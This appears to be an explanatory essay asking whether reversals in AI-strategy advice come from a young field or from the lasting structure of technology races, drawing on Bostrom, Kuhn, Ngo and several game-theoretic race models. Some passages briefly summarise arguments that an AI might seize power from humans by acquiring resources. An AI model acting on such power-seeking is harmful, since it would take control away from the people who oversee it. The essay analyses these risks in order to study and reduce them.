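# Do reversals in AI strategy come from a young field or from the permanent structure of technology races?

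## What a reversal in AI strategy is, and two explanations for it

AI strategy is the study of which actions by governments, companies, funders and researchers make the arrival of advanced AI go better. Advanced AI here means systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work. People in the field debate, for instance, whether safety-minded companies should build such systems themselves and whether governments should slow the work down. Their answers tend to reverse. A measure looks helpful until a new argument makes it look harmful, and then a further argument makes it look helpful again.

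There are two rival explanations for these reversals. The first is that the field is young and short of theory and data, so reversals will become less common as researchers learn more. The second is that reversals are inherent to the subject, so rivals racing for a powerful technology, or anyone trying to steer the far future, will keep running into them however much research they do. Stating either explanation precisely requires some terms, most of which come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

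### Signs, reversals and ladders

The sign of an action is whether its overall effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), regardless of size. Even very small actions can have an uncertain sign. In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) imagined a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list. It costs almost nothing and saves everybody time. But a more efficient department might bring advanced AI a little sooner, and if that is worse because it leaves less time to prepare, the list's main effect could be harm.

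A reversal happens when people come to see an action or goal as harmful after thinking it helpful, or the other way round, following a new argument, new evidence or a change in circumstances. Learning that a policy does half as much good as its backers hoped isn't a reversal, because the policy still does good.

Bostrom's own term is "crucial consideration", meaning one that would "overturn the conclusions we would otherwise reach" about where to direct effort. The EA Forum's *Crucial consideration* entry traces the term to a chapter he published in 2007. He gives the example of a hiker who is working out how much water to pour away to lighten the load, and then notices that the compass magnet has come loose. Everything the hiker inferred from the needle is now worthless, and the water calculation no longer matters much.

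For someone with a fixed standard of value, Bostrom defined a crucial consideration more tightly, as one that radically changes the expected value of some high-level subgoal. Expected value is the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is close to a reversal, but a crucial consideration can take a goal from very valuable to worthless without making its expected value negative. A reversal can also happen without a crucial consideration, since a fairly modest argument can change the sign of a goal whose expected value was barely above zero.

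A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations about one goal, each of which reverses the direction of the one before. Bostrom's warm-up example was whether to vote, and he took it through ten rungs (my vote won't matter; but the stakes are huge; but other voters' judgment carries almost no signal; but mine is better than theirs) before stopping because "we ran out of steam". In the EA Forum entry's shorter example, a person gives up meat because of factory farming, then starts eating it again after meeting the argument that eating animals causes more of them to exist. The person then concludes that these animals' lives contain more suffering than good, so that more of them is worse, and gives up meat again. The diet is the same on the third rung as on the first, but it now depends on a judgment about whether a farm animal's life is worth living.

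### The nanotechnology ladder

The ladder that matters most for AI strategy has seven rungs and concerns public funding for nanotechnology, here the hoped-for ability to build things with molecular precision. Bostrom took parts of the ladder from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

1. Fund it. Nanotechnology could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. Don't fund it. Armies and terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, perhaps bad enough to threaten humanity's survival.
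3. Fund it. If the technology is possible, somebody will almost certainly develop it sooner or later. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there instead, and the danger will be greater.
4. Don't add funding. The responsible people are already ahead, so more money only brings the technology sooner and leaves less time to prepare.
5. Push as hard as possible. Hardly anyone is preparing, and nobody will start until a massive project is under way. A project that starts early starts from a lower technical base and so takes longer, which means more years of preparation.
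6. Oppose extra funding. Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or ubiquitous surveillance might arrive first and remove the danger from nanotechnology. Humanity has to face the risks of those technologies anyway, and nanotechnology would do nothing to reduce them, so it is better for nanotechnology to come later.
7. Don't oppose it. A small group has little influence over national budgets, and by campaigning it would make enemies of the very scientists whom it might otherwise persuade to add safeguards.

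The fifth rung is the least obvious, and it depends entirely on a claim about when people start to take a danger seriously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nanotechnology project begun today would take twenty years and one begun in ten years would take twelve. The early project would deliver nanotechnology in year 20 and the late one in year 22. If people start preparing only when a project begins, the early start gives them twenty years to prepare and the late start gives them twelve, which favours starting early. If they start preparing today whatever happens, the early start gives them twenty years and the late start twenty-two, which favours waiting.

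Very little of the ladder came from new evidence. Its only observations are that responsible people are ahead and that few people are preparing, and somebody could have made both on the first day. The other rungs come from thinking of one more effect. Later rungs outweigh or set aside earlier ones without refuting them. For example, the medical benefits of rung one are still there on rung seven.

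The seventh rung is also a different kind of step. The first six concern whether more money for nanotechnology would be good, while the seventh concerns whether a small group should campaign publicly against it. Somebody could accept the seventh rung and still think that the money does harm. The ladder therefore contains five reversals about whether funding is good, followed by a judgment about a different action. Reversals in AI strategy often involve a similar change of question, and a count that ignores this will be too high.

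Bostrom remarked that the same template could fit other technologies, and the slides for *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* say "X-Tech" in place of nanotechnology. If X-Tech is AI, rungs three to five apply almost word for word. The sixth does not, because in it superintelligence is the technology that averts the danger.

### Bostrom's four reasons

Bostrom thought such ladders were especially likely to form for a thoroughgoing utilitarian, someone who tries to maximise total welfare, including that of civilisations billions of years from now. A person who wants a healthy family and a decent career seems to meet far fewer. Bostrom offered four possible reasons for the difference without weighing them against one another, and research would affect them differently.

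One explanation is lack of experience. Billions of people have tried to live a good ordinary life and have had plenty of feedback on what works, and evolution may have fitted their wants to what their surroundings offer. Most of what utilitarians care about is unfamiliar to everyone. Research can fill part of this gap, because companies, regulators and rival states act within years and researchers can observe the results. But people deciding now will never get feedback on the welfare of people a million years from now, however many researchers there are.

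Another is that the goal itself is hard to understand. The universe may be infinite and already contain an infinite amount of good, in which case adding a finite amount would not change the total. Trying to increase the total would then give us no way to choose between actions. Philosophical work might resolve this, though data won't, and there may be no satisfactory answer.

Bostrom also suggested that humanity may be fairly close to a turning point in history, such as the arrival of superintelligence. People may be near enough to make out some of its features and perhaps influence the outcome, but still too far away to see what they should do. They will understand more as the event approaches, and waiting improves their understanding more reliably than research does. But waiting also reduces their chance to act, so research helps only if it shows them what to do before events make it clear.

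His remaining reason is that people have recently found new concepts and ideas that are powerful tools of inquiry, and have not yet exhausted them. Of his reasons, this one is the most favorable to research. If the discoveries come in a burst because the tools are new, they should become less frequent as people exhaust the tools, at least until somebody finds new ones.

Bostrom's list partly supports both explanations. New tools and our inexperience with near events are what one would expect of a young field. The unreachable feedback is permanent on any reading, and the puzzles about infinity may be too. It also matters how ambitious the goal is. A strategist who only wants people now alive to get through the next few decades safely can ignore the infinite universe and the far future, and so avoids some of the ladders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy, has made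 a similar point about odds. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (Brinkman et al., 2026) quotes him as saying that a person who hopes for impact on a smaller scale can more reasonably claim a 60 per cent chance of doing good. For the scale that draws most people to AI, he sees "huge uncertainty about the sign" and thinks the odds are worse than 51 to 49.

### The two explanations

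The young-field explanation treats AI strategy as pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field with no shared theory, methods or standard of success. In such a field, a newcomer's argument can overturn a verdict because the verdict has little established theory or evidence behind it. As the field develops better theory and a record of what happened when people tried things, new arguments should adjust verdicts rather than overturn them.

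Brinkman and colleagues blame the pre-paradigmatic state of AI safety, but they also list a lack of clear feedback as a cause. A company learns from its sales whether it is succeeding, whereas an AI safety project can have users, citations and funding and still do nothing for safety, or do harm, without its staff ever finding out. This problem isn't obviously due to the field's youth, and it could persist as the field matures.

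The permanence explanation has two versions. In the first, about races, the effect of a step depends on who is ahead and how rivals respond, so the same step helps in one situation and hurts in another. In the second, about the far future, an action has too many distant consequences for anyone to add up. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, comes from a writer who leans toward the second version and doubts that anyone can weigh the harms of such work against its benefits precisely enough to call the balance positive or negative without an arbitrary judgment. Some of these harms are mundane. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* includes Karnofsky's remark that a researcher doing excellent safety work might do net harm by getting on the wrong person's nerves.

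Both explanations predict many reversals today, so a long list of past ones does little to separate them. They differ in what they predict as people learn more. If the field is merely young, more knowledge should eventually make people surer whether their actions help or harm. Karnofsky, however, expects his own odds of doing good to get closer to even as he learns more of the considerations he should have had in mind. That is one experienced person's impression, and a young field might go through such a stage before reaching firmer views, but it is not what one would expect from a field that is already settling down.

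### Change of verdict and change of effect

People can reverse a strategy because they learn that they misjudged its effect, or because the effect itself has changed. Someone who waters a drooping houseplant every day, then learns that it droops because its roots are rotting in wet soil, was doing harm all along. But someone who opens the windows at six on a summer morning and shuts them at eleven was right both times, because open windows cool the house at dawn and heat it at noon.

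The nanotechnology ladder contains both kinds of reversal. Rung two changes the verdict by considering weapons, which rung one had left out, though the facts are the same. Rungs three and four are more like the windows. If the responsible people are behind, extra money may keep the technology out of worse hands, but if they are comfortably ahead, it only shortens the time to prepare. This is a conditional sign, one that depends on the value of some quantity, in this case the size of a lead. If the lead vanished next year, the advice would again be to fund, even if nobody had made a mistake.

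The two kinds of reversal look alike to an outsider, because in both cases experts recommended something and then recommended against it. A reversal that corrects a mistaken verdict is evidence of a young field, and research can fix such mistakes. But when a strategy's effect itself changes, which is evidence for the permanent structure of technology races, researchers can at best tell people in advance when it will switch between helping and harming. Even with a fully mature theory of these races, experts might therefore keep reversing their advice and be right each time.

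### Three meanings of "permanent"

Calling reversals in AI strategy permanent can mean three things. The first is that no research could remove the doubt, even in principle. The far-future half of Bostrom's point about experience is an example, if it is correct that the decisive consequences lie where no feedback can come from. The second is that people could find the answer, but not before they have to decide, which is the difficulty that nearness to a turning point creates. The third is that reversals recur because the right action changes whenever conditions do, even if people understand the subject perfectly well.

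A single reversal can be permanent in one of these senses and temporary in another. The reversal in funding advice on rungs three and four would recur for as long as leads change hands, but it can be resolved, since anyone who can measure the lead and knows the rule can work out which advice applies.

Some people who seem to disagree about reversals therefore don't. A good theory of technology races could settle what to do even if the reversals never stop, provided the theory gives a rule for when the sign flips. Likewise, a researcher who says that the questions have answers and a funder who says that nobody will have the answers in time may agree about every fact and differ only over which of them to call the field's real problem. *Quotes* leaves open whether the arbitrary judgment is unavoidable permanently or only for now, and a young-field optimist could accept the second reading. The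 optimist does disagree with anyone who thinks the doubt can never be resolved, and with anyone who thinks the research won't be done before the decisions are made. These two views need separate answers, because the first is a claim about the limits of knowledge and the second is a forecast about timing.

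## The case that reversals come from a young field

People who expect the reversals to fade often compare AI strategy with older fields. Engineers don't change their minds every few years about whether steel strengthens bridges. They rely on concepts and measurements that thousands of people have checked, so a single clever argument is unlikely to overturn their conclusions. The strongest version of the young-field view is that conclusions in AI strategy flip because strategists lack well-tested concepts and have measured few of the quantities those conclusions depend on. Researchers in other fields have solved both problems, and on this view AI strategists can too.

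### A field before its first paradigm

Thomas Kuhn gave the classic account of such a field in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm here is an achievement so convincing that researchers adopt it as the model for their own work. They then agree on which questions are worth asking and what counts as an answer. Before that, rival schools compete, and each starts from different facts. One of Kuhn's examples was electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some experimenters took attraction to be the basic effect and repulsion to be a side effect, while others thought the two equally basic. A third group focused on how electricity passes through materials, and so pictured it as a fluid. Without a shared foundation, each writer had to build the subject again from the beginning. Researchers stopped arguing about foundations and turned to detailed problems after Benjamin Franklin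 explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, better than his rivals could.

Kuhn wrote about explanations of nature, not about whether policies help or harm, but his account carries over fairly easily. A verdict on slowing AI down depends on how soon advanced AI will come, who will build it and whether rivals would slow down too. Strategists in a field without a paradigm have to supply their own answers to these questions, since they can't look up accepted ones as they could in a mature field. Changing one answer may be enough to reverse the verdict.

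On Kuhn's account, a field can remain pre-paradigmatic for centuries. People had studied light since antiquity, but he thought they had no generally accepted view of its nature until the end of the seventeenth century. He also left open which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm at all. The optimistic case therefore has to rest on what strategists are missing and whether they can get it, not just on AI strategy's age.

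### How well AI strategy fits the description

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, explained why the funder was struggling to spend money on the subject as fast as it wanted to. One obstacle was that people knew of few intermediate goals that would clearly raise the odds of a good outcome if achieved. He could name some, such as certain research on making AI systems do what their designers want. But he had spent hundreds of hours discussing candidates with other veterans of the field and found very little agreement, even on whether faster or slower progress in AI would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because there were more veterans and therefore more opinions.

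Muehlhauser also found it harder to reach a clear strategy on AI than on pandemics. Open Philanthropy funded work on both with the same concern for the far future, so this concern can't fully explain the difference. The difference fits the young-field view, since people working on pandemics can draw on a long history of epidemiology. But it fits the view that races cause the difficulty about equally well, because pandemic preparedness involves no comparable commercial race.

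Muehlhauser and others had already tried to work out which goals were worth pursuing, but he wasn't sure they had got far, partly because there were many factors and researchers had studied only a few in depth. One reader disagreed that anyone had seriously tried. The reader had seen no list of plausible goals and very little of the scenario planning that strategists in other fields do routinely, and expected such work to be reasonably tractable. If the reader was right, the lack of progress is a sign of neglect, which more work could fix, whereas on Muehlhauser's account the field had already put in some effort and made little progress.

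A year later Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, wrote that the field had a small pool of active researchers at a handful of institutions. He called it "at least partially pre-paradigmatic" and noted that many researchers didn't know what others were working on or which assumptions lay behind their choices. Maas distinguished strategic clarity, having a detailed and well-grounded account of what to do and why, from strategic consensus, in which almost everyone shares one such account. He doubted that the field needed consensus. Several groups could each have their own clear account, as long as their efforts didn't wreck one another.

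His distinction exposes a gap in the evidence. The reports from 2021 and 2022 mostly document disagreement, which isn't the same as reversal, since two camps can hold opposite views for thirty years without either changing its mind. Disagreement leads to reversals only for people who have no settled view and listen to each camp in turn. Funders and newcomers are often in that position.

Allan Dafoe responded differently to the field's newness. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, he argued that funders judge research too narrowly when they value it only for the answers it produces. He estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value of AI governance research comes from other things, such as the expertise researchers gain and the trust they earn from decision-makers. For example, he predicted that any plan written many years in advance for the international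 control of AI is almost guaranteed to fail, but that people who have tried to write one will be better at making the plan that is eventually needed.

Dafoe only partly supports the young-field view. He expected early plans to fail because the possible situations vary so much in the strength of governments, the kind of danger and the relations between countries. With better theory, strategists could know what to do in each situation but not which one will come about, so Dafoe's experts would still have to recognise the one they were in.

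### What has changed since

Some of these descriptions are out of date, because there is no longer much of a shortage of research. Maas's later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, still calls the field "fairly young", but it covers a great deal of work, and he estimated that it captured at best about 70 per cent of the research on many of its questions.

The field still has few settled terms or standards of evidence. Maas's review lists a dozen names for the kind of system the field is about, from "strong AI" to "superhuman general purpose AI". Its evidence on when such systems will arrive includes philosophical arguments about how likely we are to be living in the most important century, the long history of economic growth, surveys of experts and interest rates in financial markets. Maas didn't rank these by strength, which is reasonable in a review, but if the field had a paradigm,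 its members would broadly agree on a ranking.

The 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 were still divided, though they were all asked a common set of questions. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly an improved version of the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Participants often rejected the interviewer's definition of human-level AI and answered about some other system. They also named a wide range of past mistakes, including supporting the leading AI companies, calling for a pause and ignoring policy. The sample was small and not representative. Everyone in it already took the danger of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and it included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential safety group that several participants criticised.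 Opinion in the wider field was probably more divided than the interviews suggest.

The evidence for 2025 and 2026 consists of individual judgments rather than surveys, but it points the same way. Brinkman and colleagues still called AI safety pre-paradigmatic in 2026. Maas's description of a small pool of researchers is now more out of date than his doubts about the paradigm. This is awkward for the simplest version of the young-field view, under which more researchers and papers should have brought at least a little more agreement by now. But five years is a short time by Kuhn's standards, and an optimist can fairly reply that the field has been producing the wrong kind of work.

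### Richard Ngo on thin concepts

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made that reply on the forum LessWrong around the end of 2025. Like Bostrom, he thinks that something people haven't considered can reverse their conclusions about what is good or bad. He complained that many people concede in passing that the AI safety movement sped up AI development, but that almost nobody is trying to work out how to avoid similar mistakes.

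Ngo then asked in which subjects people can draw lasting conclusions, and named physics, statistics and computer science. Each has what he calls a deep ontology. An ontology is the set of concepts people use to describe a subject, and it is deep when researchers have tested it against reality in so many ways that they can hardly imagine it being entirely wrong. For example, Newtonian mechanics was so robust that very few of its practical conclusions changed when Einstein redefined space and time.

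Ngo thinks most concepts in AI strategy are thin. Concepts can be thin because they are vague or because they are arbitrary. "Extinction" is vague because it is unclear whether humanity would be extinct if everybody had become software or lay frozen awaiting revival. "Lock-in", the idea that some set of values could come to rule the future permanently, is vaguer still. Asked whether it will happen, Ngo puts most of his probability on something that would be a very odd example of either a yes or a no. To illustrate arbitrary concepts, he compares many frameworks in strategy research to a personality test that scores people precisely on an axis unrelated to anything else known about them.

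Ngo contrasted two famous arguments, that AI might seize power from humans and that we may be living in a computer simulation. The first came with a set of connected concepts, including the claim that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire resources, and it has had a large influence. The second would matter enormously if it were right, but it added hardly any new concepts, and in Ngo's view it has had very little impact.

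A poorly developed concept can reverse a verdict on a policy even when nobody changes a forecast. "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. In a 2026 thread in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo pointed out that AI systems had improved on checkable tasks much faster than expected, but that their abilities were also more uneven than any leader of the AGI safety community had foreseen. Most people took the speed as a sign that AGI was near. Ngo thought they should also have taken the unevenness as a sign that they were confused about what they were predicting. Suppose a policy does good if AGI is ten years away and harm if it is two. If AI takes over programming in two years and running a laboratory in ten, two strategists can agree on both dates and still disagree about whether the policy does good or harm, because they mean different things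 by "AGI".

One participant in the thread doubted that the unevenness matters. They compared it to chimpanzees perhaps being better than humans at judging the distance between branches, which does them little good against a species that is far ahead in everything important. Ngo replied that he didn't mean such trivial exceptions. Another participant agreed with Ngo, arguing that "coding automation" covers a vast range of tasks and that how fast AI might improve itself could depend heavily on which of them it automates.

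### Does a new problem need new concepts?

Ngo's critic in the earlier exchange thought he was asking for too much. People can explain the danger of an AI takeover in ordinary words, by saying that AI will be much smarter than humans, will want different things and so will try to take control. The idea that humanity may one day invent something that lets anyone destroy everyone also takes one sentence and no new vocabulary. The critic accepted that solving such a problem may require new concepts, but thought people could identify it and start to worry without them. A concept's vague boundaries don't always matter, either. In the traditional stories about AI takeover everyone dies, so it makes no difference whether frozen people count as extinct.

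Ngo answered that being easy to state doesn't make an idea shallow. Galileo's laws of motion and the concept of evolutionary fitness are easy to state, and both transformed their subjects because they fit together with other concepts to produce explanations and predictions. He also refused to separate making the case for a danger from working on it, since he thinks anyone who had the concepts for a really solid argument that AI will probably cause a catastrophe would be most of the way to preventing it. The critic said that people can have good reason to act on a much lower probability than such an argument would establish. On extinction, Ngo retreated a little and said he had only called it possible that the edge cases matter most.

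I think the critic is right about how people find problems, but this does little to support verdicts about what to do. In Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder, the verdict on funding kept changing although the danger of new weapons was never in doubt. Someone can correctly identify a danger in plain words and still not know whether a given response makes it better or worse.

Ngo's diagnosis doesn't explain that ladder either. Its rungs use concepts that are clear enough, such as money, weapons and being ahead. Whether to start early depends on when people begin to prepare, which is also a clear concept, but strategists don't know when that is. The young-field view is therefore stronger if it attributes some reversals to thin concepts and others to missing measurements. These reversals would end if strategists had the concepts or measurements they lack.

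### How far the comparison with physics goes

Relativity left most of Newton's practical conclusions unchanged because its corrections are tiny at ordinary speeds, less than one part in a trillion for an airliner. An engineer who learns about relativity therefore keeps the same bridge design. The corrections matter in a few places, such as the clocks on navigation satellites, and physicists can calculate how much.

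Whether a strategic action helps or harms is often hard to settle, because that depends on the difference between its good and bad effects, which can be close in size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure does 100 units of good and 95 of harm. If a better theory raises the estimate of harm by a tenth, to 104.5, the measure goes from helpful to harmful. Even concepts as good as Newton's would leave such a verdict fragile, while quite a crude theory could correctly judge a measure that does 100 units of good and 20 of harm.

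Unlike planets, people can also react to theories about them. If a forecaster announces that a back road is the quickest way into town, drivers may fill it by the next morning. Companies and governments can likewise read a theory of AI strategy and change their plans, and some will want to defeat whatever it recommends.

This weakens the comparison but doesn't defeat it. Once drivers know all the travel times, they tend to spread out until no route is much quicker than another, and a traffic engineer can predict that pattern even though the drivers know the prediction. Computer science, which is on Ngo's list, includes cryptography, where designers assume that an attacker has read the design. They can still draw firm conclusions because they ask what any attacker with limited computing power could do, not what a particular attacker will choose. A strategist usually has to predict the choices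 of a handful of particular companies and governments, which is harder. Ngo and his critic also disagreed about whether politics is inherently chaotic. A separate question is whether even a theory as good as twentieth-century economics would settle which actions help.

### What the view predicts

If the young-field view is correct, reversals should become rarer, at least those that correct mistakes. Advice might still change when conditions do, such as the size of a leader's lead. The decline may not be steady, because a growing field produces more arguments, which could lead to more reversals for a while. Anyone who defends the view by allowing for such a period should say roughly how long it will last, since otherwise no number of reversals could count against the view.

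Estimates should also become narrower. As a baseline, *Big Picture AI Safety* compares a survey of 1,714 people, whose median date for human-level AI was 2047, with two forecasting sites whose medians were 2031 and 2032. The questions differed somewhat, so part of the gap may come from differing definitions, which was Ngo's complaint. But narrower estimates don't always settle whether a measure helps or harms. Suppose a measure helps only if the leading company is more than six months ahead, and the best estimate of its lead is anywhere from zero to 24 months. Narrowing that range to between 10 and 14 months would settle the question, but narrowing it to between five and eight months would leave strategists unsure.

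Finally, disputes should turn into questions that can be measured. Maas treats many of the field's disagreements as disagreements about what he calls strategic parameters, features of the world that determine which interventions would be beneficial, such as who is likely to build advanced AI first. Strategists can investigate some of these directly. Much of the research that Muehlhauser had found most informative by 2021 concerned measurable things, including the growth in computing power used for AI and the supply chain for advanced chips. The dispute on the fifth rung of Bostrom's ladder could also become a measurable question if historians worked out when people began to prepare for earlier dangerous technologies, and whether they waited until a large project was under way.

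Supporters of the view disagree about which research would do most to bring this about. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argued in an EA Forum article that any ambitious goal needs some strategic analysis, and they distinguished strategy research from research on values or tactics. Ngo would rather people stopped trying to produce strategy research as such and did the kind of theoretical and experimental work that gave earlier fields their concepts, as the inventors of probability theory and information theory did.

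One sceptic of strategy research thinks that many crucial considerations remain undiscovered, but that such research has found nearly all the ones it can reliably find. The sceptic invited the research's supporters to prove this wrong by producing valuable results within a few years. If the sceptic is right, reversals would also become rarer, because strategists would have run out of ways to notice their mistakes. A drop in the number of reversals is therefore weak evidence that the field has matured, unless estimates have also narrowed and measurements have settled some of the old disputes.

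## The case that races for powerful technology always produce reversals

Even with the theory and data of a mature field, AI strategists could keep reversing their advice, because they would still be advising people in the middle of a race.

A developer can usually go faster by testing less, so closer competition tends to make developers less careful. A company that is a few weeks ahead may win everything, and its level of care then determines the risk to everyone else. The transition to advanced AI also happens only once, so nobody can try both a pause and a sprint and compare the results. If this argument is right, an action that affects the race will help in some states of the race and do harm in others, and better theory won't change that.

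### A four-month slowdown

An example with invented numbers shows how little it takes to reverse a strategy. The leading company has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it builds advanced AI at its present pace, and each extra month of preparation lowers that chance by one percentage point. Its only rival has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. Whichever company builds advanced AI first determines the outcome. The leader is considering a four-month slowdown.

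If the lead is known to be six months, the leader slows down, still arrives first, and the risk falls to 16 per cent. If the lead is instead equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months, the average is still six, but there is a one-in-three chance that it is shorter than four. In that case the rival arrives first and the risk is 40 per cent; otherwise it is 16 per cent. The overall risk is 24 per cent, higher than the 20 per cent the leader started with.

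When the lead could be anywhere from zero to twelve months, even a one-month slowdown does slight harm. The four-month slowdown breaks even when the chance of losing the lead is one in six, which is the chance if analysts can narrow the range to between three and nine months. If they can narrow it to between four and eight months, the slowdown is clearly good. The rival's carelessness matters as much as the lead. If the rival's risk were below 28 per cent, instead of the assumed 40, the four-month slowdown would help even with the original range of zero to twelve months.

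So two analysts can share a theory, agree that preparation reduces risk, and still give opposite advice because one has a better estimate of the lead. But in this example, the rival never reacts.

### Knowing where the rivals are

Race models are mathematical models of rivals who react to one another and trade safety for speed to be first with a technology. Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that is equally bad for everybody. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when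 μ is small, a team can win by skimping on safety. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is an equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. It is easiest to follow when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. The benefit of winning instead of a rival equals the team's safety level times its enmity. With *n* teams, the cut also makes disaster slightly more likely in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals μ divided by the product of enmity and *n*, up to a maximum of 1.

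Information changes the answer. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. For two teams with enmity 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Skimping pays (μ = 0.5) | Skill counts (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 50% | 0% |
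| Only their own capability | 78% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that, throughout their model, a race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Once teams know their own capabilities, publishing them lowers the risk if skimping on safety matters more than skill to winning, but raises it if skill matters more. A campaign for openness would therefore be right in one race and wrong in the other. In 2013 they thought the case where no team knows any capabilities described AI research fairly well, because people knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Companies that have since trained successive generations of models know much more about where they stand. They can still choose whether to publish their capabilities, but which choice is safer depends on the kind of race.

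The effect of adding teams can also reverse, though this is rarer. More teams usually means more danger, but if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes it more likely that one is strong enough to win without taking risks. At enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 19 to 44 per cent when μ, the importance of skill, is 2, but lowers it from 3 to about 1 per cent when μ is 5.

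### Penalising unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that fining developers who skip precautions can go wrong in two ways, even though regulation seems safer than openness. It simulated a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some always take precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Developers earn a small market reward each round and a prize 2,500 times as large for finishing. Unsafe developers save the cost of precautions and move faster, but may lose everything in a disaster.

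The outcome depends first on how long the race is. In a short race of 100 rounds, the prize outweighs the other payoffs. If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast and everyone is unsafe, each gains 1.5 times as much per round but keeps it only if no disaster happens. Developers as a group therefore do better by being unsafe when the chance of disaster is below a third. Individual developers still have an incentive to be unsafe at much higher risks, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. The population settles on safety only when the chance of disaster is above 78 per cent.

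A rule against unsafe development therefore helps when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 per cent, is unnecessary above 78, and lowers welfare below 33. In a race of a million rounds, the market reward matters far more than the final prize. Developers' choices again go against their common interest in a middle range of risk, but now because they are too cautious, and Han and colleagues concluded that policy there should promote risk-taking. A strategist who learns that advanced AI is much closer than people thought might have to reverse their advice without having made any mistake about regulation.

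Part of this reversal comes from the choice of whose losses to count, and the numbers depend heavily on that choice. The model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. It leaves out people outside the race, even in the version where the racers share the loss from a disaster. Suppose a disaster also did outsiders ten times as much damage as a developer gains from a safe race. Unsafe development would then be worth it only if the chance of disaster were below 4 per cent, instead of 33 per cent. The threshold would still exist, but for a technology that could kill everybody, the region in which penalties do harm may be too small to matter.

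Later work on the same model found ways to make regulation less likely to switch from helpful to harmful. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reviewed results on a scheme that lets developers promise to be safe and punishes only those who break their promise. Blanket penalties suppress useful innovation when the risk is low, whereas the voluntary scheme reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle zone and largely leaves the low-risk zone alone. This matters because, as Han pointed out, data on a technology's risk are scarce early on, so regulators often can't tell which zone they are in. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found that less regulation was needed when developers were on a network where a few had many more connections than the rest. However,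 their simulated networks had at least 100 players, and the race to build the most advanced AI involves only a handful.

### When a pause pays

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence usually object that each country gains by cheating. In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out when that is true. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose either to pause, which makes their AI completely safe, or to race, which makes them faster but brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if they win. They based that figure on surveys of AI researchers. It falls in the double-digit range that, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might come to tolerate if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

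Everything then turns on C, the cost of losing control of the AI, measured in units of the benefit of a safe win. Let *q* be a state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. In the case where the winner takes everything and luck plays only a small part, the formulas reduce to two thresholds:

- If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when C is at least 5.2*q* − 1.
- If the rival races, pausing is the better reply when C is at least 19.7*q* − 1.

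If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. When the two states are level, *q* is 0.5 for both and the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. Each state would pause if it trusted the other to, and race if it didn't, so diplomacy could secure a pause. If the frontrunner's chance of winning rises to 73 per cent, the laggard's first threshold rises to 2.8. The laggard would then race even against a frontrunner that had paused, and the frontrunner would race in reply, so trust could no longer secure a pause. At 88 per cent, the frontrunner's second threshold falls to 1.4, and it pauses whatever the laggard does, while the laggard goes on racing. Over this range, a growing lead first rules out a joint pause and then makes a one-sided pause attractive to the frontrunner, even though C stays at 2. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports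 behaviour like the laggard's in a laboratory race, where participants tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

The reversal here is in whether a pause serves a state's own interest. The effect on everybody's safety stays the same, because any racer who wins brings the same 15 per cent risk and any pauser brings none. The four-month slowdown could do harm only because the rival was more dangerous than the leader. An advocate of racing therefore has to argue that the rival would be more careless, which is a claim about the rival's conduct, not about the logic of races.

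Roussel and colleagues list other limits. The game is played once, with two players and two choices, and C is fixed although governments act on what they believe it to be. They think the perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in 2023. This evidence suggests a rise but doesn't show whether any government's C is near 2.

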